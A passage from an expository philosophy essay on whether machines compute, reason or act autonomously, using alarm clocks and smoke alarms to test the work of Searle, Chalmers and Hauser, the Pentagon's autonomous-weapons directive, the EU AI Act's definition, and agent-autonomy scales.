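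Preston compares this with money. A piece of paper is currency only if a central bank gave it that status, but once the bank has done so, the paper is objectively currency. Similarly, if the chip's designer labelled high as 1, the chip computes AND even when it runs all night in a locked warehouse. Preston still thinks Searle was right on an important point, which is that chemists and biologists can say what the things they study do without first finding out whether anybody has labelled them.

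Preston responds to one of the objections to Searle's argument in Endicott's *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996). Endicott pointed out that some ways of treating a thing are correct, such as treating the people at a conference as adults. Preston replies that labelling a high voltage "1" isn't correct in that way, because a designer could equally well have labelled it "0".

On Preston's account, then, a machine must have had a designer in order to compute, but nobody has to be using it at the time. The conditions for an alarm's ring to be a warning are very similar.

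### Whether computers do the work or replace it

Preston took a harder line in a separate essay, *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?*. He calls computers "replacing-technologies", meaning devices that give us the result of a human activity without the activity taking place. For example, British factory workers once paid a "knocker-up" to tap on their bedroom windows with a pole before a shift. An alarm clock also gets workers out of bed, but without anyone tapping on the window. He thinks computers have replaced calculating in the same way, because they produce the answer by a different process from the one people used to carry out.

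His main reason is that engineers can break down everything a computer does into mechanical operations that are not about anything, such as erasing a mark. A person's complex action, he says, breaks down into simpler actions that the person still means to do, such as carrying the 1 when multiplying 34 by 12. He concludes that adding more mechanical operations to a computer won't produce thought.

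A critic can reply that what people do can be broken down in the same way. The person carries the 1 by means of nerve cells firing, and no single cell intends anything. Preston would presumably answer that a cell's firing isn't a step in the calculation. But then the computer's steps may not be found at the level of erasing marks either.

Preston denies here that computers compute, which seems odd because he says in the paper on assignment that they literally do. In that paper he also distinguishes the original concept of computation, which applied to people, from the one we now apply to machines. When Turing was writing, a "computer" was a person. The two papers are consistent if machines compute in the newer sense but not the older one. Whether a machine calculates then depends partly on which concept we are using.

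### The accidental calculator and the faulty alarm

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein asked whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagined one that came into existence by accident and gives the product of 25 and 20 when someone accidentally presses its keys or an animal walks over it. Wittgenstein was inclined to say that signs belong to mathematics only if they also have a use outside it, such as in counting or building. By that standard, the accidental machine has produced the marks "500" but hasn't yet multiplied anything. Preston's account seems to imply the same, because nobody has assigned numbers to the machine's states.

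If a shopkeeper's calculator were knocked off the counter and the fall pressed its keys, the marks on its display would still belong to a system of numerals that people use every day, even if nobody looked at them. This machine lacks that connection to a system in use, rather than a present user.

Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised a further problem about mistakes. If a joint in the warehouse alarm's circuit corrodes and the siren starts to sound when *either* sensor is high, the manager will call this a malfunction. But somebody who wanted a more sensitive alarm could have built the same circuit on purpose, and would say it was working perfectly. Kripke concluded that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on the program its designer intended, so we can't tell by examining the machine alone.

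Whether anything about a circuit itself makes its answer wrong matters more for reasoning than the choice between AND and OR, because reasoning can be done badly. If nothing about the circuit makes an answer right or wrong, then the computer in the empty office gets the correct total only by a standard that people have supplied, though they need not be there to apply it.

### What a circuit would have done

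Searle's opponents think he set too weak a test for whether a machine is running a program. After the event, we can always find some way to pair the movements of molecules in a wall with the steps of WordStar. David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the pairing must also hold for what would have happened in other circumstances. If somebody had pressed a different key, WordStar would have done something else, and there is no reason to think the wall's molecules would have changed to match.

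The warehouse alarm meets this requirement. On a night when only sensor A detected smoke, the siren would have sounded if B had detected smoke too. A tape of last night's siren, played back at the same times, would make the same sounds but fail the requirement, because the sensors don't affect it.

Chalmers showed that this requirement is still too weak, using a system that is almost an alarm clock. It has a clock, which passes reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For any simple program that receives no input, we can label the clock's first state as the program's first state, its second as the program's second, and so on. If the program could have started in a different state, we use another dial position to represent that starting state. The system would have gone through the right series of states from each dial position, so it seems to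 run every such program.

Chalmers's solution was to require that the program's states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the machine, and the machine's parts must affect one another as the program specifies. The alarm's three wires meet this requirement, unlike the successive ticks of a clock, because the voltage on the third wire depends on the other two. Chalmers accepted that one system can still implement several computations at once. On his account, the warehouse alarm implements both AND and OR without anyone having to choose between them.

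Dewhurst reaches a different conclusion by defending Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* of computation. On this account, a "digit" is a group of physical states that the mechanism treats the same way. If 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts have the same effect on the siren's switch, they are the same digit, whatever anyone calls them. Dewhurst says that the circuit computes because it processes digits according to the pattern in the voltage columns, but that it computes neither AND nor OR until somebody labels those digits.

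Dewhurst accepts that if a chess computer and a computer that predicts share prices happened to have identical internal structures, they would be performing the same computation. Only our use of them would make one about chess and the other about shares. The same should be true of addition. The office computer processes digits without anyone's help, but the digits stand for sums of money only because people say so. Dewhurst therefore agrees with Searle that the meaning of the figures depends on people, but holds that the machine does the computing on its own.

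None of this explains what a circuit *ought* to do. After the joint corrodes, the warehouse alarm processes its digits in a new way, which we can describe just as accurately as the old one. Mechanists often respond by appealing to a mechanism's function. Bishop and Nasuto report that Marcin Miłkowski, for example, grounds the functions of evolved mechanisms in natural selection. Natural selection might supply a standard for brains, but an alarm's function comes from people, so Kripke's point still holds for alarms.

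### Choosing a description is not the same as making it true

White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, agrees with Searle that we must choose certain concepts before we can describe something as a computation. He denies that this makes computation observer-relative, since the same is true in much of science. To describe how a cell reads DNA, biologists group the bases into threes, each of which stands for an amino acid. The code is partly arbitrary, but there are good physical reasons why cells keep using the same one.

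White's clearest example is a melting ice cube. Physicists explain the melting by an increase in entropy, which they define using large-scale quantities such as temperature and pressure. They chose those quantities because people live at that scale and couldn't track every molecule, but the ice melts whether or not anyone is interested in its temperature. White also borrows Aristotle's example of a doctor who builds a house, and does so as a housebuilder rather than as a doctor. We need to describe the doctor as a housebuilder to explain how the house got built, but nobody has to be watching for the explanation to hold.

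This seems right as a reply to step 3. We must choose how to describe the alarm's circuit, but it doesn't follow that our choice makes the description true. The reply doesn't fully answer Preston, though, because a designer who calls a high voltage "1" does seem to be assigning it a number, whereas a physicist who calls an ice cube cold isn't assigning it a temperature.

### The same dispute about language models

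Recent papers have applied the argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly to ask whether such systems could be conscious. Bishop and Nasuto argue that running the right program would not be enough to make them conscious. They draw on a 2026 paper by Alexander Lerchner, who uses the term "abstraction fallacy" for mistaking a computational description for the physical process it describes. According to Lerchner, computation needs a "mapmaker", a living agent who divides continuous physical processes into symbols.

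On this view, adding sensors doesn't help. A smoke sensor connected to a language model would produce a voltage, which a converter calibrated by an engineer would turn into a number, so the model would still handle only numbers. Bishop and Nasuto think that states matter to a system only if it maintains itself as an organism does, by continually producing its own parts. They don't rule out an artificial system of that kind, but more programming would not turn an alarm into one.

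They also reject the mechanistic reply. Even if a computation has to match the machine's causal structure, they say, somebody must decide where the system's boundaries are and which physical states to group together. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that scientists make such decisions but deny that they are as arbitrary as labels. No experiment could show that it is a mistake to label the high state 0, but an experiment can disprove a claim about the machine's parts. For example, if somebody describes the warehouse alarm as responding to sensor A alone, we can hold A high and switch B between high and low. The siren will change with B, so the description is false.

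Ma and Kanai require that a property stay the same when we rename the system's variables, and that it depend on parts that constrain one another. A bimetallic strip, the part that bends with temperature in many old thermostats, responds to heat whatever we call its states. But at the level of detail they consider, it has only one variable, so it has no parts that constrain one another. A lookup table that only stores the right answers also fails. A standard chatbot is a less simple case. It performs complicated operations while producing each word, but Ma and Kanai say it lacks a continuing internal state from one session to the next. Any information that carries over is stored outside those operations, for example in the text of the conversation.

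Neither paper settles whether a language model reasons, because both are about consciousness, and a thing might reason without being conscious. But Ma and Kanai's method suggests a way to investigate reasoning too: change an intermediate step in a model's work and see whether its conclusion changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the conclusion didn't depend on that step. This test works even if nobody finds the conclusion useful, although somebody has to decide which conclusions would follow from the altered step.

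### Cal, the pocket calculator

Even if a machine computes without a user, it may not be thinking. In 1991 Larry Hauser presented a short argument that his pocket calculator, Cal, thinks, because calculating is thinking and Cal calculates. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) contains the argument, Rapaport's comments and Hauser's reply.

Hauser demands that any test that excludes Cal also apply fairly to people. If thinking requires consciousness, he says, then we can never verify that anyone else thinks. If it requires signs to have causal connections with the things they stand for, as Dretske held, then numerals are a difficult case, because numbers don't cause anything. Hauser also argues that if he could follow a procedure himself, and doing so would count as calculating, then Cal calculates when it follows the same procedure. This is almost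 the opposite of Preston's view that the human activity has disappeared.

Rapaport considers whether the person using Cal, rather than Cal, calculates. He holds that whatever executes a procedure for calculating can be said to calculate, and Cal executes one. With an abacus, it sounds plausible that the person calculates, because the beads move only when somebody moves them, which makes the abacus a tool in the same way as a hammer.

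Rapaport objects instead to the word "thinking". In a minimal sense, anything with at least one mental ability thinks, and he is willing to say that Cal thinks in that sense, much as he is willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats. In a maximal sense, thinking requires all or most mental abilities, connected with one another. Cal has no general theory of arithmetic. It can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers, so a person has to do both.

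Hauser replied that a difference in amount isn't a difference in meaning. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense. He also pointed out that if thinking requires the full human range of abilities, his cat doesn't think either.

To test how little is enough for calculation, Rapaport borrowed an example that he credited to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. It gives the right answer every time, but it seems absurd to say that it calculates. Rapaport suspected that the boundary lies between things that carry out a procedure and things that merely display a result. Like Cal, the warehouse alarm carries out a procedure, since it goes from two inputs to an output. If that counts as drawing a conclusion from two premises, the alarm reasons in a minimal sense, though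 most people who ask whether machines can reason have something more demanding in mind.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Ada Lovelace raised a different doubt in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything. It could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow an analysis, but it could not anticipate analytical truths. Her description also fits an alarm clock, which rings at seven because somebody set it to.

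Turing replied to several versions of the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One version is that machines never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't come from what they had been taught or from following well-known principles. Another version is that machines never surprise us, and he replied that they surprised him very often. He thought people find the objection convincing because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

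Machines can easily surprise people, however. Hauser and Rapaport mention that many pocket calculators can raise a number to a power if one presses the multiplication key and then "=" repeatedly, a feature that manuals often leave out. Bishop and Nasuto retell an example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which programs that manipulated symbols for other reasons turned out to make regular patterns when someone displayed their memory contents on a screen. We might say that one of these programs drew a circle, but the idea of a circle played no part in its design and seems to have come from the observer.

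Mathematics is a better test because a proof has to meet standards that mathematicians set in advance. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published mathematics manuscripts that one of its AI models produced, many with computer-checked proofs. To apply Lovelace's objection to them, we have to separate three jobs.

The first job is posing the problem. When a manuscript answers a question already in the literature, mathematicians posed that question and decided, often over decades, that it was worth answering. In this respect the model resembles Cal, which does nothing until somebody presses its keys.

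Lovelace's objection mainly concerns finding the steps. If a proof is new, nobody knew its steps, so nobody could have ordered the model to take them. People ordered it to look for a proof, which is a much less specific instruction than setting a clock for seven. Lovelace's claim that a machine has no power to anticipate truths would then be false of this model. Turing's reply applies to the defence that the model learned from proofs people wrote, since mathematicians learn the same way. It would matter more if people had guided the model past the difficult steps, and a finished manuscript may not show whether they did.

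The remaining job is checking, and a person may do little of it. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it looks. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result claimed in the manuscript, just as the warehouse manager has to confirm that a high voltage means smoke. Mathematicians also have to find out whether the result is new. If a manuscript has no computer-checked proof, experts have to read the argument, which commonly takes journals many months.

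Suppose nobody opens the file containing one of the checked proofs. Searle would say that the file contains only magnetic or electrical states until someone interprets them. But people designed the proof language before the model used it, so on Preston's account the states already stand for a proof. Each step follows from earlier ones even if nobody reads the proof, although no mathematician would know the theorem until someone read it.

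## What standards, laws and philosophers mean by autonomy

A computer that searches for a proof all night with no mathematician present is autonomous in the sense most engineers use, and so is an alarm clock. A follower of Immanuel Kant would probably deny that either is autonomous, but they need not disagree with the engineers, who mean operational autonomy, while the Kantian means self-governance. Written definitions often mix the two senses or add another condition, so whether an alarm qualifies can depend on a single clause. Such definitions are evidence of little beyond how people use the word, since amending the EU's law on AI to cover alarm clocks, for example, would not change how the clocks work.

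### Working without an operator

Roboticists broadly understand autonomy as "the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period of time", according to *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). One night may not be long enough to count, but a smoke alarm with a ten-year battery surely qualifies. This definition doesn't require the machine to do anything difficult in that time, or to do anything at all for most of it.

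Definitions of this type differ over whether a person who only watches counts as operating the machine. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) quotes a California law on driverless cars that defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a human operator". A car that needs someone to watch it therefore doesn't qualify as autonomous.

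The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator can override. By the same reasoning, a smoke alarm with a hush button would be no less autonomous, even if someone were ready to press it. The word "further" also matters, because someone has to activate the weapon first, just as someone has to set an alarm clock.

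Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version of the directive had "human operator" where the new one has only "operator". This makes little difference, because the new version defines an operator as a person.

The Department calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general type, such as any tank of a certain model. The weapon may find, track and rank possible targets, time its shot and steer itself to the one selected, because the two categories differ only in who picks the target.

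This distinction divides alarms in an unexpected way. The user of an alarm clock has chosen whom to wake and at what minute. The owner of a smoke alarm has chosen only a type of event, and learns which fire it is when the horn sounds. If ringing were an attack, the clock would be semi-autonomous and the smoke alarm would be autonomous. (Waking a partner who wanted to sleep until nine would be what the Department calls an unintended engagement.)

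The Department defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and sets no minimum for how sophisticated the identification must be. Under that definition, even a smoke alarm, which only responds when a reading passes a threshold, could be said to select something. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy radar transmitters by the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous under the directive. The weapon most like an alarm is a mine, which may wait for years until something sets it off. The directive does not cover mines, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon, so the Department does not have to decide whether a mine selects its victims.

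The two categories can also overlap, because an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Just Security describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. Whether such a drone is autonomous therefore depends partly on what its owners permit it to do.

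American usage may soon change. In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. A separate targeting doctrine, which the military approved that April, describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine contrasts this with current practice, in which a person starts the action. Smoke alarms in large buildings have long worked in the newer way, ringing by themselves while an operator monitors them from a control panel.

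### The EU's condition that a system must infer

The EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems and certain AI models, so its drafters needed a definition that excluded ordinary software. Article 3(1) describes an AI system as machine-based and designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings, such as predictions or decisions. It may adapt once in use, but does not have to. *Recital 12* explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to run without human intervention.

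This requirement is easy to meet under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which exclude only systems that people have to work entirely by hand. A system that needs somebody to enter its input still has some independence, provided that no human controls the output manually or specifies it "explicitly and exactly". A smoke alarm meets the requirement because nobody specifies when it will ring. An alarm clock is more doubtful because its user sets the ring to the minute. On a strict reading, the clock has no independence, even if everyone in the house is asleep when it goes off.

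Both alarms fail the inference condition in any case. According to the recital, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", which fairly describes an alarm. A wind-up clock also fails a more basic condition, because the European Commission holds that an AI system must be "computationally driven".

Without that exclusion, a smoke alarm might count as inferring something. The guidelines quote ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI vocabulary, which defines inference as reasoning that derives conclusions from known premises, and a note in the standard allows rules and raw data as premises. A generous reader could take the sensor's reading as one premise, the threshold rule as another, and the horn as signalling the conclusion. Citing a 2024 OECD memorandum, the Commission divides a system's life into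 a building phase and a use phase. It sees no conflict between the standard and the Act, but it understands "infers how to generate outputs" as mainly about the building phase. The builders must have used machine learning, or encoded knowledge from which the system can draw conclusions.

That boundary is hard to defend in places. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis count as AI, although human experts supplied the knowledge they reason from. A chess program does not count if it searches ahead for the best move and scores positions with a formula its programmers chose. The Commission points out that the chess program does not need to learn from data, but neither do the expert systems. It is easier to accept the exclusion of a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's temperatures.

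Suppose a manufacturer replaces a smoke alarm's fixed threshold with a classifier trained on thousands of sensor readings from toast and from real fires. The new alarm is arguably an AI system, though it needs people as often as the old one did. In practice, then, nearly every system meets the autonomy condition, and whether it counts as AI depends on the inference condition. The guidelines blur this by treating inference as key to bringing about autonomy, which, if strictly true, would mean that a fixed-threshold alarm has no autonomy even after running by itself for ten years.

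### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Some writers treat autonomy as the top of a scale. Thomas Christian Bächle's essay *The age of machine autonomy?* (HIIG, 2023) sets out three levels and refers readers to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. An *automatic* system reacts to a simple threshold. An *automated* system follows detailed rules that people worked out in advance. An *autonomous* system finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations that nobody planned for step by step.

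A thermostat that works by a bimetallic strip is automatic, and one with separate programs for weekdays, nights and holidays is automated. One that learns when the household is usually at home, and starts the heating accordingly, is at least approaching autonomy.

All of them can run through a winter without intervention, so the robotics definition does not distinguish between them. The scale instead measures how far people worked out the device's responses beforehand. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. In its first weeks, a learning thermostat may need more attention than a bimetallic strip, because it learns from people's corrections.

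A smoke alarm is a clear example of an automatic device. An alarm clock is also automatic if we count the set time as its threshold. It becomes automated once it has different settings for Saturdays.

Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, use a longer scale based on how much of an activity the human body still supplies. With a hand axe, the body supplies the energy, the movement and the aim. Machines and automats take over the energy and the routine movements, but people still set the aims, watch the process and solve unexpected problems. An alarm clock seems to belong with the automats. Tools with "embedded technical autonomy" rank higher because they can solve some problems themselves. Semi-autonomous tools, the next level, also set some of their own aims. The paper's example of a semi-autonomous tool is a social robot whose user keeps forgetting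 the door key. The robot records this in the user's profile and starts playing memory games with them. Full autonomy, the sixth form, is hypothetical.

Bächle doubts that autonomy is a property of machines. He borrows a distinction between self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, and self-directedness, the freedom from outside control. Nothing has either completely, so he concludes that autonomy is a feature of the relations between people and machines. A smoke alarm isn't self-sufficient, since it can't change its own battery, but Bächle stresses that people aren't completely self-sufficient either. His argument doesn't show that we should stop comparing machines by how long they run or by who chose what they do.

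### One agent and five kinds of user

On scales like these, autonomy tends to rise with ability, but Feng and colleagues think the two can vary separately. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer has designed it to work without its user's involvement, so the developer chooses how autonomous it is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it ask the user before every step.

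To show this, they describe one agent with a fixed model and fixed tools. Its user always makes the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. Only the user's role changes, through five levels:

- As an *operator*, the user plans the work and stays in charge throughout. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code.
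- As a *collaborator*, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted and divides the tasks. Both then work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent or ask for changes, but may have no means of taking control directly.
- The user then becomes an *approver*, and at the highest level of autonomy an *observer*.

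An operator in this list is a hands-on user, unlike the operator of a power station, who may only monitor the equipment. Feng and colleagues also use the word "user" unusually broadly, for whoever first requests the agent's services, including another AI. By their measure, an agent that has to consult a second AI at every step therefore has low autonomy, even if no person is monitoring either of them. Under the robotics definition, it would have high autonomy.

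They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs constantly in the background, doing large numbers of calculations unsupervised, but it has little agency because it can do so little. An agent that can browse the web, write documents and run code, but regularly stops to ask its user for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy.

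An alarm clock is like the calculating agent but has even fewer options. Its user is asleep when it goes off, so doesn't even observe it working. Whether it has any agency depends on what counts as an intention, and Feng and colleagues use the word loosely, for whatever prompts an action. Taken literally, this could give a smoke alarm a trace of agency, because smoke prompts its horn to sound. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem because they discuss only AI agents, which they define as containing at least one AI model.

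Companies that sell AI agents don't agree on what an agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". An alarm clock meets that definition if the task is to wake someone at seven. It doesn't meet the definition used by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which requires language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, as only one of five dimensions. The others are interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time.

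### Governing oneself by reasons

The definitions so far mostly concern who or what is absent while a machine runs, whereas Kant was concerned with where the rule comes from. For him, a person is autonomous when they act on a law they give themselves through their own reason. People who do whatever they happen to want are not autonomous in this sense, even if nobody is controlling them.

Hooker and Kim, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI researchers have mistaken independence for autonomy. They quote a widely cited definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, in which an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", and one by Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, in which its goals are "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". Both definitions are stricter than the AI Act, which requires a system to have objectives but allows a developer to write them into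 the code. An alarm clock has no agenda of its own, because a person decided that it should ring at seven.

For Hooker and Kim, having one's own agenda still isn't enough. They imagine a child who answers that 2 + 2 is 5 and boasts that this was his autonomous choice. The child was independent, but he has misunderstood what autonomy is. Their own account goes as follows:

1. Behaviour is autonomous action only if the agent's reasons can explain it, in addition to its physical causes.
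2. Reasons can explain behaviour only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet in order to be coherent.
4. So no autonomous action is unethical.

Step 1 is enough to exclude an alarm. We can explain a mosquito's bite through chemistry and biology, but it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger and decided to bite. It would be just as unreasonable to suppose that an alarm clock considered when its owner had to wake and decided to ring. A hiccup isn't an action either, although holding one's breath to stop it is.

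For Hooker and Kim, a machine would be autonomous if it produced coherent reasons for what it did and acted on them. It wouldn't need feelings or sympathy. They don't exclude the clock for being a mechanism, since human decisions have physical causes too, and the same behaviour can be explained by both causes and reasons. They add that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of the robot's movement rather than a reason for it, so a robot that just does whatever its network outputs is no more autonomous than the mosquito.

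Step 3 rests on the idea that a reason that justifies my action justifies the same action for anyone to whom the reason applies. Suppose a student sets off the fire alarm to get out of an exam. If everyone with that reason did the same, people would stop leaving when alarms rang, and the exam would continue. Hooker and Kim would therefore call the student's reasoning self-contradictory.

But the plan isn't incoherent in any ordinary sense. It relies on most people not setting off alarms for fun, and the student knows that they don't. We can easily explain the false alarm by the student's reasons, and a head teacher who punishes the student assumes that the student acted. Hooker and Kim must deny that the student acted, because they hold that unethical behaviour "is not an exercise of agency in the first place". One can reject steps 3 and 4 and still accept step 1, which is enough to distinguish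 self-governance from independence.

Funk and Coeckelbergh see a danger in calling both robots and people "autonomous". The word describes how a robot works, but when applied to people it usually carries a moral claim about freedom and responsibility. Someone who doesn't notice the difference may ask whether a robot is to blame for an accident, when the engineers meant only that it has no remote control.

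In *Autonomy*, Wheeler tries to connect the two senses through the idea of control. James Watt's governor controls the speed of a steam engine, and a *self*-governing thing controls at least some relevant part of its own behaviour. It needn't control everything that affects it. A good footballer can't control the wind but can allow for it and still place a free kick exactly. Wheeler then takes from the philosopher Margaret Boden three respects in which a thing's control over its behaviour can vary: how far its own past experience shaped the mechanisms that direct that behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose from within rather than from an outside designer's plan, and how far it can reflect on them and change them.

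Wheeler illustrates Boden's second respect with a computer simulation of birds, in which each bird follows three rules: don't get too close to your neighbours, don't get too far away, and match their speed. The birds form a flock that stays together around obstacles, though forming a flock isn't one of the rules. Wheeler notes that many things organise themselves in this way, including some chemical reactions, so self-organisation can't be sufficient for autonomy.

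An alarm clock scores zero in all of these respects. A smoke alarm that learned from presses of its hush button would score a little for experience. Wheeler thinks even a high score is not enough for full autonomy, which also requires an agent to be able to form its own plan for its life and revise it in light of what happens to it. He grants self-driving cars only a milder autonomy, which they have because people give them significant control over some activity.

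### The alarm clock under each definition

The clock in this table is an ordinary one that somebody has set for seven.

| Definition | Does the clock qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics usage | Yes, if one night is long enough | "A protracted period of time" |
| California's law on driverless cars | No | It doesn't drive a vehicle |
| Pentagon directive on weapons | No | It isn't a weapon, and its user picks the "target" |
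| AI Act, autonomy condition alone | Doubtful | Its user specifies the output exactly |
| AI Act, whole definition | No | It doesn't infer, because people wrote its only rule |
| Automatic, automated, autonomous | Only as automatic | It reacts to a threshold |
| Six forms of tool | Only as an automat | People set its aim |
| Five user roles | Autonomous, but not an AI agent | Its user is asleep, but it contains no AI model |
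| OpenAI's definition of an agent | Yes, read literally | "Independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" |
| Anthropic's definition of an agent | No | No language model directs it |
| Autonomy as one of five dimensions of an agent | Yes, once set | It runs "without external guidance" |
| Franklin and Graesser; Luck and d'Inverno | No | Its goal comes from its user |
| Boden's three respects | No | It doesn't learn, organise itself or reflect |
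| Kantian autonomy | No | It has no reasons for ringing |

An alarm clock most easily counts as autonomous under definitions that require only the absence of people. These definitions seldom include a condition to exclude alarms, probably because their subject already excludes them, as a directive on weapons does not cover clocks. Such an exclusion implies nothing about whether an alarm acts by itself. A smoke alarm, for example, would arguably meet the rest of the Pentagon's definition if it were classed as a weapon.

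The drafters of the AI Act deliberately excluded simple machines because of how those machines arrive at an output. Hooker and Kim exclude the mosquito because nothing it does comes from reasons of its own, and the same applies to a clock. A machine can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The smoke alarm with the trained classifier would infer, in the Act's sense, whether smoke came from toast or from a burning sofa, but the reasons for telling them apart would still belong to the people who made and bought it.

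## Tests for telling a tool from an agent

Designers, computer scientists and philosophers of biology have proposed tests based on what a device does, or would do in other circumstances, not what it is called. The table compares four such tests, which give different results for the same five devices: a hammer, an alarm clock, a smoke alarm with a fixed threshold, a thermostat and an imaginary bedside device that learns how to get its owner out of bed. Each morning the bedside device plays a sound from a large library, times how long the owner takes to get off a sensor in the mattress, and gradually favours the sounds that work fastest.

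| Device | Attention: does it work while its user thinks about something else? | Adaptation: would it act differently if its actions had different effects? | Self-determination: does its present state help to predict its next one, once we know its surroundings? | Self-maintenance: does it keep itself in working order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | No | Yes, oddly, while it lies in a drawer | No |
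| Alarm clock | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Smoke alarm | Yes | No | No, if it has no memory | No, though it signals a low battery |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | A little | No |
| Learning wake-up device | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Attention: the hammer in the hand and the clock by the bed

Noessel, in *Fait Accompli*, an excerpt from a book for designers, calls a hammer a tool because it takes up part of the user's attention for as long as the job lasts. An internet search is also a tool, since the results appear almost as soon as the user asks for them. But Noessel calls a saved search that reports new results as they turn up an agent, because it works while the user is busy with something else.

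An agent in Noessel's sense monitors a stream of data, waits for a trigger, and then applies rules and exceptions to determine whether and how to act. The data can be as simple as the date and time or a temperature reading. An alarm clock seems to qualify, with seven o'clock as the trigger and perhaps weekends as an exception. Smoke alarms and thermostats seem to qualify too. Noessel's short definition also mentions "narrow artificial intelligence", which a wind-up clock hardly has. But he treats agency as a matter of degree, so the clock may still count as an agent near the bottom of the scale.

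He distinguishes agents from assistive technology, which helps people do a task themselves. Software that lists available flights is assistive, while software that watches fares for weeks and alerts the traveller to a good one is an agent. By this distinction, the same alarm clock can be an aid when someone wakes at four and checks how much sleep is left, and an agent when its alarm goes off at seven.

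Noessel anticipates an objection from philosophers that a light switch could be described as monitoring a stream of data, the position of its own lever, and turning on the light when that position changes. He admits that one could therefore call the switch an agent, but doubts that this would be useful. He sees the concept of an agent as "less of a discrete and testable aspect of a given technology" than a productive way of thinking about the technology. A designer who thinks of a light switch as a product can improve its shape, whereas one who thinks about the problem it solves may replace it with a motion detector.

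He could have given a firmer answer. Flipping a switch takes the user's attention at the moment the light comes on, just as hammering does, so by his own contrast the switch is a tool and the motion detector is an agent. But this contrast classifies ways of using a device rather than devices themselves. An egg timer would be a tool while the cook watches it and an agent once the cook goes into the garden, though its mechanism runs the same way in both cases.

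A device can also pass this test and still exist entirely for people. Noessel distinguishes automation, which is meant to remove the human, from agents, which are meant to serve one. He uses the example of a smart thermostat, whose purpose is to keep its user comfortable.

### Adaptation: if ringing made people sleep more deeply

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) looked for a difference in the system itself, and proposed, roughly, that an agent is a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to price.

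In the paper's worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 if it heads left. If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse has enough turns to find out, it will start heading left. It should also head left if the cheese goes back to the right but the ice makes it slip three times out of four.

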